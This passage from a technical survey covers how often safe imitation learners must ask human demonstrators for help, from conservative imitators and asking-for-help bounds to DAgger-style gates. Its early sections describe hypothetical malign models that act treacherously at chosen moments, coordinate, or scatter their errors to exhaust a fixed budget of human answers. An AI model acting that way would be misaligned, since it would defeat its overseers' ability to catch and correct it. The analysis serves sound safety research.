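Christiano gave no derivation for the square, but small shifts take many samples to detect. By a bound in *Knows What It Knows*, estimating a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 flips, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. If a malign model's shift could be as small as δ/ε, the same scaling would produce the square.

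Kosoy considered the extension to random models mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, since query probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinitely many queries. A tighter safety target would also require more queries. Christiano thought that halving the permitted excess risk of catastrophe, relative to the demonstrator's own risk, would at least double the number. Cohen doubted that it was possible to do better, and he had not proved that his imitator could do even that well. He was 75% confident that the problem was his proof technique and not the algorithm.

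### The dispute over 2¹⁰⁰

The ratio ε/δ is the total weight of the malign models divided by the weight of the correct one. Christiano assigned significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Under a prior that favours short programs, each additional bit of length halves a model's weight, so a malign model 100 bits shorter than the correct one gets 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. Christiano said a gap of that size would not be surprising in programs of a trillion bits. At a billion queries a second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 40 trillion years.

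Even a much smaller gap would require too many queries. A ten-bit advantage implies roughly a thousand queries, 20 bits a million and 30 bits a billion. If the conjectured square is right, half as many bits would lead to the same number of queries. Whether people could answer all the queries may therefore depend on a difference of 20 or 30 bits between trillion-bit programs, and nobody in the thread had a way to measure that difference.

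Cohen's best guess was that malign models are longer than the correct one. He reasoned that a malign model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter program. Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than its own subroutine. For example, a short program might generate a detailed simulation of a person and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, using the simplest model would be enough to solve the inner alignment problem. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on the problem in case his view was wrong. In other replies, he explained why the workload might be tolerable even if it was.

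One claim was that the query count would grow only logarithmically for a long time. Most models that outweigh the correct one at the start are wrong about ordinary things. If the demonstrator writes a paragraph, at least half of those models would probably have predicted something else. Cohen was not convinced that this logarithmic phase would ever end. Christiano answered that it must end if any malign models exist, since they predict ordinary paragraphs correctly. His answer seems right, because ordinary evidence cannot distinguish between models that predict it equally well.

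Even the logarithmic phase could be long. If each answer eliminated half the remaining weight, a prior weight of 2 to the power −10¹⁴ would require 10¹⁴ answers. Most of the evidence would have to come from existing recordings, or from answers that each eliminate far more than half of the weight.

Cohen also pointed out that a model's weight does not determine how many queries it causes. A malign model might have a trillion times the correct model's weight, but if it deviates only once, one query is enough to stop it. Christiano replied that a 100-bit advantage leaves room for about 2¹⁰⁰ different malign models, all shorter than the correct one, since padding the shortest with extra bits produces others.

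Padding a malign model with meaningless bits would not add queries, since copies that behave identically all fail together. Extra bits can add queries if they specify when each copy departs from the truth. Choosing one moment among a billion decisions takes only 30 bits, so a 100-bit advantage would allow a separate malign model for every decision, each with a 70-bit advantage left. Cohen's point therefore helps if there are few malign models and each has a large prior weight, but a prior over all short programs gives little reason to expect that. He accepted the padding argument in principle but suspected that each variation might carry some overhead.

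The longest argument was about whether malign models would spread out their errors. The participants treated these models as planners, since a program that simulates a planner behaves like one. Cohen argued that some moments are much better for treachery than others, so many models would choose the same moment, and a single query would eliminate all of them. Spreading the errors out would exhaust the demonstrator, but an individual model gains nothing from helping to do that.

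Christiano replied that a popular moment is a bad choice if the imitator is almost certain to query then. If people are willing to answer a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign models, some opportunity among the best billion or so must pass without a query, and a model that failed to use it would be making a mistake.

Cohen answered that the imitator queries whenever a top model dissents, rather than choosing in advance which moments to guard. Every deviation therefore triggers a query. This defends the safety guarantee only if someone answers every query. Christiano instead assumes a fixed budget of human answers. Once it runs out, the imitator has to stop or act without asking.

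Other participants doubted that the models would act so selfishly. Evan Hubinger suggested that deceptive models might coordinate. A commenter named Ofer noted that one such model might prefer another's success to its own likely failure. Cohen thought that models with such preferences would have little weight. But models don't need to cooperate to spread out their errors, because a prior over all short programs includes some that err at arbitrary times.

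Cohen said that he cared about the long-run percentage of decisions that require a query, not the total. Even a huge number of queries could be tolerable if malign models go long enough without erring. But that interval has to be long relative to the number of models. If a billion models each err about once in a billion decisions, at independent times, there is on average one error per decision at first. With 2¹⁰⁰ models that each err once in a trillion decisions, the imitator would have to query at practically every one of the first trillion decisions.

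### Attempts to shrink the ratio

The designer cannot safely avoid these queries by raising alpha, the caution parameter. Koen Holtman, another participant in the thread, imagined ten billion models with equal weights and an alpha of one in ten thousand. If the models have all predicted equally well so far, only 10,000 of them count as top models, and the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If all the bad models then act against the operator at the same moment, the top models agree and the imitator does not query. With alpha below one in ten billion, all the models count, and the correct one forces a query by disagreeing.

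Kosoy looked instead for a prior that would give malign models less of an advantage. The malign model she and Christiano had in mind describes a universe whose inhabitants simulate the imitator's situation to influence it. Any model must specify where in its universe the imitator's data appear. A malign model can do this with little loss of prior probability, because its inhabitants deliberately target situations where predictions matter. Kosoy proposed a prior in which the rules for locating the data lower every model's probability very little, which would cancel that advantage.

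Christiano doubted anyone could write down such a prior accurately enough, since an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect correct and malign models alike, so the ratio would stay much the same, and they did not resolve the disagreement. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues used the conservative imitator to constrain an optimizer. They kept the threshold rule for choosing top models and still required a sufficiently small alpha, so the same ratio matters there.

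### The cost of running every model

Christiano argued that an efficient learning system would probably run just one model most of the time, as a trained neural network does. Kosoy's algorithm has to run many, which could multiply the computation needed for each decision by ε/δ. In the worked example, the demonstrator answers about 1,000 queries over the system's lifetime, while the computer may have to run about 1,000 models at every decision until their errors eliminate them. For moderate ratios, computing power could therefore limit the system before human attention does. At a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, answering the queries and running the models are both impossible.

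Kosoy expected that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible models without running all of them. She suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly, and that larger ones may be even more alike. Such a population might rarely query the human because its members share the same errors. Cohen said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning and agreed that neural networks might have correlated errors.

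### When every system asks at once

Kosoy's sketch also assumes that a query can never turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, an assumption she said people should question. Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same moment.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the sales program, and each queries on 0.1% of its decisions. If the queries are independent, about ten copies need help at any one time. But the copies share the same models, so an unfamiliar event such as a product recall could make them all query at once. A team large enough for ten simultaneous requests would then face 10,000, even though the average query rate might be the same in both cases. A fleet of robotaxis has since had a similar problem.

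Kosoy answered that people would start with a single AI project, rather than trillions of robots under human oversight, and have it research how to organize the rest. This would prevent a rush of simultaneous requests at the start, but the project would still have to solve that problem before anyone deployed many systems that depend on human answers.

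## Query bounds that rest on similar situations or on restarts

Every query bound so far depends on a list of demonstrator models and the prior weight of each. Some theorists do without this prior. They either have the system compare a new situation with earlier ones in which the demonstrator answered, or assume that the environment restarts. Restarts lower the bound far more than comparisons do, mainly because the learner can start again after a mistake.

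### Why resemblance alone is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never restarts and can query a demonstrator (a "mentor"). The payoff of each decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and the agent's regret is the demonstrator's chance minus its own. The paper proves that if the number of queries grows sublinearly with the length of the run, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, the demonstrator would certainly have avoided a catastrophe that the agent almost certainly causes.

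The sales program can illustrate the proof. Suppose clients differ only in the size of their order, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is split into equal bands, and the program either offers a discount or refuses. In each band, a coin toss decides which answer is safe. The other answer carries a small risk of ruining the company. That risk is highest in the middle of the band and zero at its edges, so the safe answer can change from one band to the next without a jump in risk. The program therefore learns nothing about the next band from a query in this one.

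The number of bands has to lie between the number of queries and the number of decisions. If there were too few bands, the agent could query in all of them. If there were as many bands as decisions, each would be so narrow that a wrong answer would do almost no harm. In that case, if the risk rises by at most one unit per unit of order size, even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

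With a million decisions, 1,000 queries and about 31,600 bands, at least 97% of the bands never receive a query, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of those. An average wrong answer has only a 1 in 126,000 chance of ruining the company, but there are about 484,000 wrong answers, so the company's chance of survival is about 2%. With 100 million decisions, 10,000 queries and a million bands, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

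The theorem holds even if the agent sees the whole sequence of orders in advance. But it is a worst case, and few real representatives would follow a policy that flips at random thousands of times as order size increases. The way to avoid this result is to assume that the demonstrator's policy is less erratic.

### The two assumptions that rescue the agent

The smooth change of risk in this example is a case of what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the demonstrator chose an action in one situation, that action should be almost as safe in a similar situation as whatever she would choose there. Write μ(s, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and m(s) for the demonstrator's choice. The assumption is that for some number L,

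|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Each situation is described by n numbers, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. The choice of description matters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing size as a single number would violate the assumption, and a suitable description would place the two spots far apart.

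The banded example satisfies local generalization, so the agent must also assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy that produces each possible pattern of yes and no. In the banded example, the VC dimension equals the number of bands, which grows without limit. If the representative instead discounts every order above some cut-off, the VC dimension is 1, because no such policy discounts a small order but not a larger one.

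An adversary who chooses the orders can defeat a learner even on a class of cut-offs, by always picking a size between the largest order refused so far and the smallest one approved. For classes of finite VC dimension, the theorem therefore requires smooth inputs, meaning that no narrow range of situations can be much more likely than it is under some fixed baseline distribution. New orders then seldom fall into the shrinking gap between refused and approved sizes. Alternatively, the class can have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits a learner's mistakes even against an adversary.

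Learnability cannot replace local generalization either. If any departure from the demonstrator's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove this impossible with sublinear queries, even when inputs are smooth and the VC dimension is finite.

### Asking when no similar case is on record

The 2025 algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class and a record of situations in which it has asked for help. At each decision, it does the following:

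1. It proposes an action, drawn at random according to the weights of the policies that favour it.
2. It searches the record for the nearest situation in which the demonstrator took that same action.
3. If that situation is farther away than a threshold ε, it queries, takes the demonstrator's action and adds the case to the record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. Whether or not the situation is familiar, it also queries with a small fixed probability, and uses the answer to lower the weights of policies that predicted something else.

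Step 3 limits the risk added by each mistake. If the proposed action is wrong but the demonstrator took it in a situation within distance ε, local generalization limits the added risk to L × ε. Step 5 limits the number of mistakes, since the learner needs some feedback even in familiar situations. The product of these two limits bounds the total added risk and tends to zero as the planned run gets longer.

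An agent following this rule queries in different situations from the conservative imitator. It asks in a completely new situation, where the imitator would act alone if its top models agreed. But it may act without asking when plausible policies disagree, if it has a similar case on record. It can therefore take an action the demonstrator would never take, as long as the action is nearly as safe as hers.

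The random queries also give some protection if the class of policies is wrong. After the ban on discounts in the earlier example, an agent that queries at random on 3% of decisions would take about 33 decisions on average to get an unexpected answer, which would reveal the change. The theorem would no longer apply, since it assumes that the demonstrator's policy is fixed and belongs to the class.

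### How many queries a million decisions would take

The 2024 paper proves that the number of queries grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n the dimension of the space of situations. The 2025 paper lowers this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both bounds also contain factors for the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the situations. With those factors set to 1, a run of a million decisions gives the following query rates:

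| Dimension n | 2024 bound | 2025 bound | Decisions before the 2025 bound falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

At one decision per second, 10⁸ decisions take about three years. In the rows for 10 and 100 dimensions, the learner has no practical prospect of becoming independent of the demonstrator, and a client's email or a street scene could easily take more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues call the bound only barely sublinear when n is large.

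These figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need far fewer queries. The published algorithm would still make about this many, because its random queries alone account for the percentages in the table. The designer sets the probability of a random query to T^(−1/(2n+2)) before the run, and it stays the same however much the agent learns. Lowering it would reduce the number of queries but weaken the guarantee.

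The rate therefore falls only when the designer plans for a longer run. When the run length is unknown, a standard workaround is to start over with a doubled horizon each time the old one runs out. Each doubling would lower the rate of random queries by about 16% in one dimension and by 3% in ten dimensions.

Random queries put less strain on a person than their number suggests. In the 2025 algorithm, the agent takes its proposed action in a familiar situation whatever the answer, so it doesn't have to wait for one. A person could in principle answer in batches, although the proof assumes that each answer arrives before the next decision. Only queries about unfamiliar situations need someone on call. The bound on those is T^(n/(n+1)), again with the other factors set to 1. For a million decisions, this is about 1,000 queries in one dimension, compared with 32,000 random ones. In ten dimensions,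 it is 285,000.

Those 285,000 queries reflect the difficulty of covering a ten-dimensional space. If every situation must lie within ε of a recorded case, the number of cases needed in n dimensions grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ. With ten dimensions and a million decisions, the algorithm sets ε to about 0.28. At a slightly stricter threshold of 0.25, the bound would allow 4¹⁰, or more than a million, queries about unfamiliar situations. The figure also depends on setting the largest distance between situations to 1. Doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by 2ⁿ, or 1,024 in ten dimensions.

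The safety guarantee weakens as the query bound rises. The ceiling on the added risk of catastrophe over the whole run equals the query rate, ignoring a logarithmic factor and again setting constants to 1. In one dimension, the agent may make about 32 mistakes that each add at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 3%. In ten dimensions, the ceiling is 53%, so a company would pay for answers to about half of the agent's decisions and still get almost no assurance of safety.

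The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one first action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot tell which is which. Many earlier theorems covered only how well an agent did from wherever it had ended up, so an agent stuck in Hell could count as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's run with the run the demonstrator would have had from the same start, and prove that the average gap in reward tends to zero with no more queries than before.

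They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it must measure distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. They also expect that starting from recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to rely on queries alone to cover the whole space.

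### Finitely many situations

The formulas no longer depend on dimension if the number of possible situations is finite. Kosoy assumed this in her work on delegative reinforcement learning (2019), in which an agent can hand decisions to an adviser in an environment with irreversible mistakes. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, her method also assumes a finite number of hypotheses about the environment, so that the agent can compute its posterior weights. Given enough time, such an agent can query in every state, which is impossible if no situation ever occurs twice.

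Her bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states, so the same problem returns. Twenty yes-or-no features of a client already give 1,048,576 states, and each further feature doubles the number. Maillard and colleagues (2019) also assumed finitely many states and let the agent request demonstrated runs from its current position. According to Plaut and colleagues, the number of requests can be proportional to the number of decisions in the worst case.

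Kosoy's result is stronger in one respect, because the adviser need not be good at the task. If she takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's average reward approaches the best achievable. The 2025 work guarantees only that the agent approaches the demonstrator's own performance. When no available person does the job well, Kosoy's kind of delegation could therefore let the agent do better than its adviser, though it would still need people's attention to learn which actions are safe.

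### What changes when the environment restarts

If the learner can restart, a fatal mistake ends only one episode, and the learner keeps what it has learned. Theorists can then bound the number of mistakes or the loss of reward instead of ruling out catastrophe. Sayedi and colleagues already showed how much a learner can reduce its queries if it is allowed a few errors.

A learner with restarts can also choose which situations to ask about. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, trace queries about single situations, rather than whole runs, to earlier work that includes Judah and colleagues (2014), who reduced active imitation learning to ordinary active learning. In active learning, the learner picks the examples it wants labeled.

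Suppose an episode consists of 100 decisions, each with its own unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. If the learner can choose which order sizes to ask about, each label halves the interval that could contain a cut-off, so 20 labels locate one cut-off to within a millionth and 2,000 labels locate all 100. In favourable cases like this, the number of labels grows with the length of the episode multiplied by the logarithm of the precision. If the orders are drawn at random, the same precision takes roughly a million labels per cut-off. This saving is possible only when the learner can search the demonstrator's policy by halving, which it cannot do with the manager from the previous section, who approves one request in a million.

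### The eluder dimension

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that covers both kinds of case. In selective sampling, the learner meets situations one at a time, and in each it predicts the right action and decides whether to ask the demonstrator. Her answer is a random draw from her action probabilities, and the learner aims to match her most probable action. It queries only if, under some model that fits her earlier answers well enough, the most probable action could differ from its prediction.

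The number of queries depends on how often a model can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong about the next situation. The eluder dimension measures this as the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, at every point, some model is close to the truth on all earlier situations but differs clearly from it on the current one. For a rule that adds up ten weighted features, the eluder dimension is of order ten, because answers in about ten sufficiently different situations determine the weights. For the manager with a million possible requests, it is 999,999, because every untested request may still be the one she approves.

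The bound also depends on the demonstrator's margin, the difference in probability between her favourite action and the next. If the margin always exceeds ε, the number of queries is at most about

eluder dimension × log(number of models) / ε².

A representative who offers a discount with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4 has a margin of 0.2. With a million models, an eluder dimension of 10 and constants set to 1, the bound is about 3,450 queries, regardless of how many clients write. For the manager's million possible requests, the same formula gives about 350 million queries.

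The bound also allows a query in every situation with a smaller margin. If the representative is equally likely to go either way on a tenth of her emails, the program may go on asking about that tenth indefinitely. A conservative imitator would eventually stop, because randomness in her choices is not enough to make it ask. In other cases, the imitator can need more queries than a selective sampler. In the sales table from the first section, models A and B both favour the discount, so a selective sampler choosing between them would not query at all, while the imitator would query now and then until it had ruled one of them out. But the sampler would always offer the discount, although the representative refuses it at least three times in ten.

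Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the bounds must depend on a quantity of this kind. For T decisions, there is a class of √T models on which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T in some instance. With a million decisions and a class of only 1,000 models, a learner can have to either make about 1,000 queries or incur a regret of about 1,000, even though mistakes are not fatal. Restarts therefore do not make every count logarithmic. If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, a smaller quantity, the disagreement coefficient, can replace the eluder dimension.

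The same paper extends the method to episodes of H decisions. With the numbers above, and a separate class of models for each step, the bound becomes H² × 3,450, or about 3.1 million queries for episodes of 30 decisions. The paper also constructs a task in which any learner that has only recordings of the noisy demonstrator needs a number of runs proportional to 2ᴴ, and 2³⁰ is about a billion. The interactive bound assumes that the demonstrator has clear preferences only in situations that the demonstrator's favourite actions would lead to, not in every unusual situation the learner gets into. This weaker assumption matters because a human driver, for example, may be much less sure what to do in an emergency than on a familiar road.

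If no single person is competent in every situation, the learner can ask several. A chess program might learn from one expert on openings and another on endgames. In the version for M experts, every query goes to all of them, so each query takes up the time of M people.

### When live answers beat recordings

Foster and colleagues, by contrast, prove that without further assumptions about the class of policies, live access to the expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, even in forgiving environments. This holds for noisy experts too. It is compatible with the billion recordings because the two results set different targets for the learner. Foster and colleagues ask it to do as well as the noisy expert herself, while Sekhari and colleagues ask it to do as well as someone who always takes her favourite action. A learner can copy a representative who is right 60%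 of the time, mistakes included, much more easily than it can work out from her recorded runs what she would do without the mistakes.

The conclusion also depends on how the expert's effort is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, while Li and Zhang count single labelled decisions. Li and Zhang's comparison uses the recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss in total reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert makes every later decision. A low μ means the expert can quickly repair a mistake. They assume a deterministic expert whose policy is in the learner's class.

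Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy for an episode, picks one moment at random, asks the expert what she would have done there, and updates the policy. To get within D of the expert's total reward, it needs about μ × H × log(B) / D labels, where H is the number of decisions in an episode and B is the number of policies in the class. Behaviour cloning needs about R × H × log(B) / D recorded decisions, where R is the largest possible total reward. Live labels therefore require less total effort from the expert as long as one label takes less effort than R/μ recorded decisions.

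Take episodes of 1,000 decisions worth up to one point each, a million policies, a μ of 10 and a permitted shortfall of 10 points. Ignoring constants, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Runs | Labelled decisions per run | Labelled decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1.4 million |
| DAgger with whole runs labelled | 14,000 | 1,000 | 14 million |
| Stagger | 14,000 | 1 | 14,000 |

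DAgger's bound requires as many runs as Stagger's, so by this analysis, the other 999 labels in each run do not reduce the number of runs needed. Li and Zhang explain that an expert who labels a whole run gives the later labels before the learner has used the earlier ones.

Asking for one label per run also scatters the queries as much as possible. For each label, the person has to understand an isolated moment from a run she did not take part in. If that takes 30 seconds and her answer takes one second, as in the burden example of the first section, a live label takes as much of her time as 31 recorded decisions. Stagger would then take about 119 hours of her time and behaviour cloning about 384. Stagger's advantage shrinks from a hundredfold to about threefold, and it would vanish if μ were above roughly 32.

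In experiments on four simulated robots, Stagger often matched behaviour cloning with half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the easier tasks. The expert was a trained network, so switching took no time. If a person needed even a few seconds to switch for each one-second answer, halving the number of labels would not make up for the added time.

### A few answers after many recordings

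A learner can also start from recordings and ask only about what they leave out. Li and Zhang constructed an example in which this greatly reduces the human's work. An agent travels along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong action makes it fall, with no chance of recovery in that episode. Even with the right action, it occasionally slips onto a safe slope. From the slope, the right action leads back to the edge, and a wrong one leads to a rest area. An agent that does not know how to leave the rest area stays there until the episode ends.

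The expert never takes a wrong action, so she never enters the rest area, and no recording shows how to leave it. A behaviour cloner has to learn the right action for nearly every position on the slope, because a single error there can strand it. An agent that starts with live labels alone sees little of the edge, because its early policies fall off the cliff. If it also has recordings that cover the edge, it survives long enough to enter the rest area by mistake, where one answer from the expert shows it how to leave.

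Let S be the number of positions and H the number of decisions per episode. By the theorem, behaviour cloning can remain far below the expert after a number of recorded runs proportional to S, and so can Stagger after a number of live labels proportional to H × S. The combined method matches the expert with about S/H recorded runs and a constant number of live answers. With 1,200 positions and 100 decisions per episode, ignoring constant factors, behaviour cloning can fall far short after 120,000 recorded decisions and Stagger after 120,000 live labels, while the combined method needs 12 recorded runs (1,200 decisions) and a handful of live answers. In a simulation of about this size, 800 recorded decisions were enough for the combined method to learn much faster than either alternative with the same total number of labels. With only 200, it first had to explore the edge.

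Li and Zhang designed the example to show the largest benefit. In general, they guarantee only that the combined method is not much worse than the better of its two sources. The agent in the example also learns by making mistakes, which are harmless only because the episode ends and another begins. A sales program facing its first threat of a lawsuit would have no recording to go by, like the agent in the rest area, but it would have to ask a human before replying.

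### The bounds side by side

T is the number of decisions without restarts, and the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors in T.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Queries or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent, no restarts | Local generalization only | None in the worst case if queries are sublinear | Must grow in proportion to T |
| Asking when unfamiliar, 2024 | Local generalization, learnable policy class | Added risk of catastrophe tends to zero | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
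| Asking when unfamiliar, 2025 | The same | The same, and average reward approaches the demonstrator's | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many states and hypotheses, adviser takes only safe actions | Average reward approaches the best achievable | Enough time allows a query in every state |
| Selective sampling | Mistakes are affordable, demonstrator's model is in the class | Limited regret against her favourite actions | Eluder dimension × log(models) / margin², plus the unclear cases |
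| Stagger | Restarts, deterministic expert in the class, repairable mistakes | Shortfall of at most D | μ × H × log(B) / D |
| Recordings plus live answers | Restarts, the cliff example | Matches the expert | About S/H recorded runs and a constant number of answers |

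## How often learned policies ask scripted supervisors for help

These formulas give upper limits on how many questions a learner may have to ask. To measure how many questions trained systems actually ask, researchers usually replace the human demonstrator with a program that can supply the right action at every step, which lets them count requests exactly. This scripted supervisor may be a hand-written controller or a policy that has already learned the task by trial and error.

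The learners are neural networks without a conservative imitator's guarantee. A separate rule, the gate, decides at each step whether the network or the supervisor acts. Different gates use different warning signs, and the supervisor's workload depends heavily on which sign the gate uses.

### Asking when the predicted error is large

SafeDAgger, an early gate from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), predicts the learner's mistakes. The learner was a network trained to drive a simulated racing car from camera images. The supervisor was a rule-based driver that received the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars from the simulator. A second network learned to predict from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set threshold. When it predicted a larger difference, the supervisor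 drove. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that the difference exceeded it on roughly a fifth of the initial training images.

The car was tested for up to three laps on each of three new tracks. Trained only on recordings, but with the gate switched on, it completed every lap. The supervisor drove for 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. In an hour of driving, that would be about 4 and 6.5 minutes, or about 7,700 and 11,700 queries at the simulator's 30 decisions a second.

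Three more rounds of training reduced the supervisor's share. In these rounds, the supervisor labelled only the 70,000 images that the gate flagged, equal to 39 minutes of driving. Afterwards, the network completed every lap alone. Zhang and Cho also trained a network with ordinary DAgger on the same number of images, drawn at random from up to 390,000 per round. This network improved more slowly, and its need for the supervisor fell much less. The gate therefore helped by selecting more useful images, mostly of sharp bends and other cars.

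Nine clean laps are weak evidence that crashes are rare, because a car with a 28% chance of crashing on each lap would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. The gate also compares only steering angles, so a network that brakes too late will not trigger a query unless its steering is also wrong.

A human driver could not take over within a thirtieth of a second. Zhang and Cho also trained the gate to predict errors one second ahead and saw a similar trend, but one second is far less than the 30 seconds allotted in the first section's example for switching control to a person and back.

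### Asking when several networks disagree

A learner's action can match the supervisor's by accident. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) showed this with a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance upright. The paper compared two gates that let the learner act in the same fraction of all possible states. The first let it act when its output was close to the supervisor's. The second let it act when the outputs of ten networks trained on the same data had low variance. The states allowed by the first gate were scattered and often dangerous, and the learner merely happened to agree with the supervisor there. Those allowed by the second were mainly close to states in the training data.

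EnsembleDAgger combines the two tests, so the learner acts only if its networks agree and their average is close to the expert's action. This is safer, but the expert must supply an action at every step, either for comparison when the networks agree or to control the robot when they disagree. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the same arrangement and notes the advantage of reducing the delay of a human decision. A human expert would have to steer continuously, even while the robot used its own actions.

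Menda and colleagues measured reward and state that they did not try to minimize queries. Without the comparison, the gate has to query the expert only when the networks disagree. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this simpler gate produced better learners than the comparison alone for the same loss of reward during training.

The ensemble is the closest of these early gates to a conservative imitator, since both compare several models. But the variance can stay under the gate's limit even when one network disagrees with the rest. Suppose four of five networks propose a force of 0 and the fifth proposes 0.5. The variance is 0.04, so the gate doesn't ask for help if the limit is 0.05, one of the values that Menda and colleagues tested. A conservative imitator that treated all five models as plausible would ask, because they have no action in common. The gate avoids a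 query here, but it makes a mistake if the fifth network is right.

The gate also treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. The paper acknowledges that this fails where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach its goal. For example, if a robot regularly crosses a narrow ledge, the gate will treat the ledge as safe even though the robot could still fall.

### Fewer handovers, usually more answers

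SafeDAgger's share of driving time does not measure how often control switches between the learner and the supervisor. Hoque and colleagues found that it switches very often, because the gate uses the same prediction to call the supervisor and to return control to the learner. An intervention can end after a step or two if the gate wrongly predicts that the learner can cope.

Their alternative, LazyDAgger, has two thresholds. The robot calls the supervisor when its predicted error is above the upper one. While the supervisor is in control, the method measures the error directly by comparing the supervisor's action with the one the robot would have taken, and it returns control only when the difference falls below the lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds is meant to prevent constant switching, as in a thermostat. During training, the method also adds random noise to the supervisor's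 actions so that the training data includes recoveries from a wider range of states.

Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, using policies trained by reinforcement learning as supervisors. Each run began with 4,000 recorded decisions and continued for 50,000 or 75,000 more. LazyDAgger matched DAgger's performance with 88% fewer supervisor actions. Since DAgger asks the supervisor at every step, this implies a query rate of about 12% during training.

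Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wrote in 2022 that LazyDAgger reduces context switches but makes more queries in total. One can check this with what Hoque and colleagues call the cutoff latency, the switching time above which LazyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger. Under their burden formula, it equals the number of extra supervisor actions divided by the number of switches avoided.

| Task | Reduction in context switches | Extra supervisor actions per switch avoided |
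|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | None |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |
| Smoothing simulated cloth | Not stated as a percentage | 1.5 |
| Folding real cloth | 60% | 0.28 |

The remark is therefore right for four of the five tasks. The exception is HalfCheetah, where LazyDAgger saved the most switches. The comparison for Ant makes SafeDAgger look better than it was, because SafeDAgger used much less help but also learned the task less well.

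The method seems to work partly because of the extra answers. When Hoque and colleagues removed either the noise or the direct comparison with the supervisor's action, the supervisor acted less often, but the learner usually performed worse.

The cloth-folding test used a real robot arm and a person who chose actions by clicking and dragging on an image. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle, with at most 15 actions per trial. It had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the test. The table gives totals over ten trials.

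| | Recordings only | SafeDAgger's gate | LazyDAgger's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Context switches | None | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor actions | None | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |
| Supervisor's share of actions | 0% | 24% | 48% |
| Supervisor actions per success | – | 17 | 5.4 |

LazyDAgger's query rate was twice SafeDAgger's, but it needed less than a third as many supervisor actions per successful fold. If a switch took 15 seconds and an action took one second, each success would take about seven minutes of a person's time with SafeDAgger's gate and about 45 seconds with LazyDAgger's. A low query rate can mean that the robot queries its supervisor too rarely to finish the task.

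Both gates also missed some errors. In five of the 20 trials with a gate, the robot failed because it did not ask for help, even though its action differed greatly from what the supervisor would have done.

These counts also leave out the work of choosing the thresholds. Hoque and colleagues had to repeat an experiment for every new setting, which requires more supervision, and they list this as a problem for future research.

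### A hundred robots and ten supervisors

With many robots, a gate must also set the order in which they get help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied fleets in which all robots share one policy and learn from every intervention. Its main simulations ran 100 robots with 10 scripted supervisors for 10,000 steps, a total of one million robot decisions. Each supervisor can help only one robot at a time, so help can cover at most 10% of those decisions, however many robots need it.

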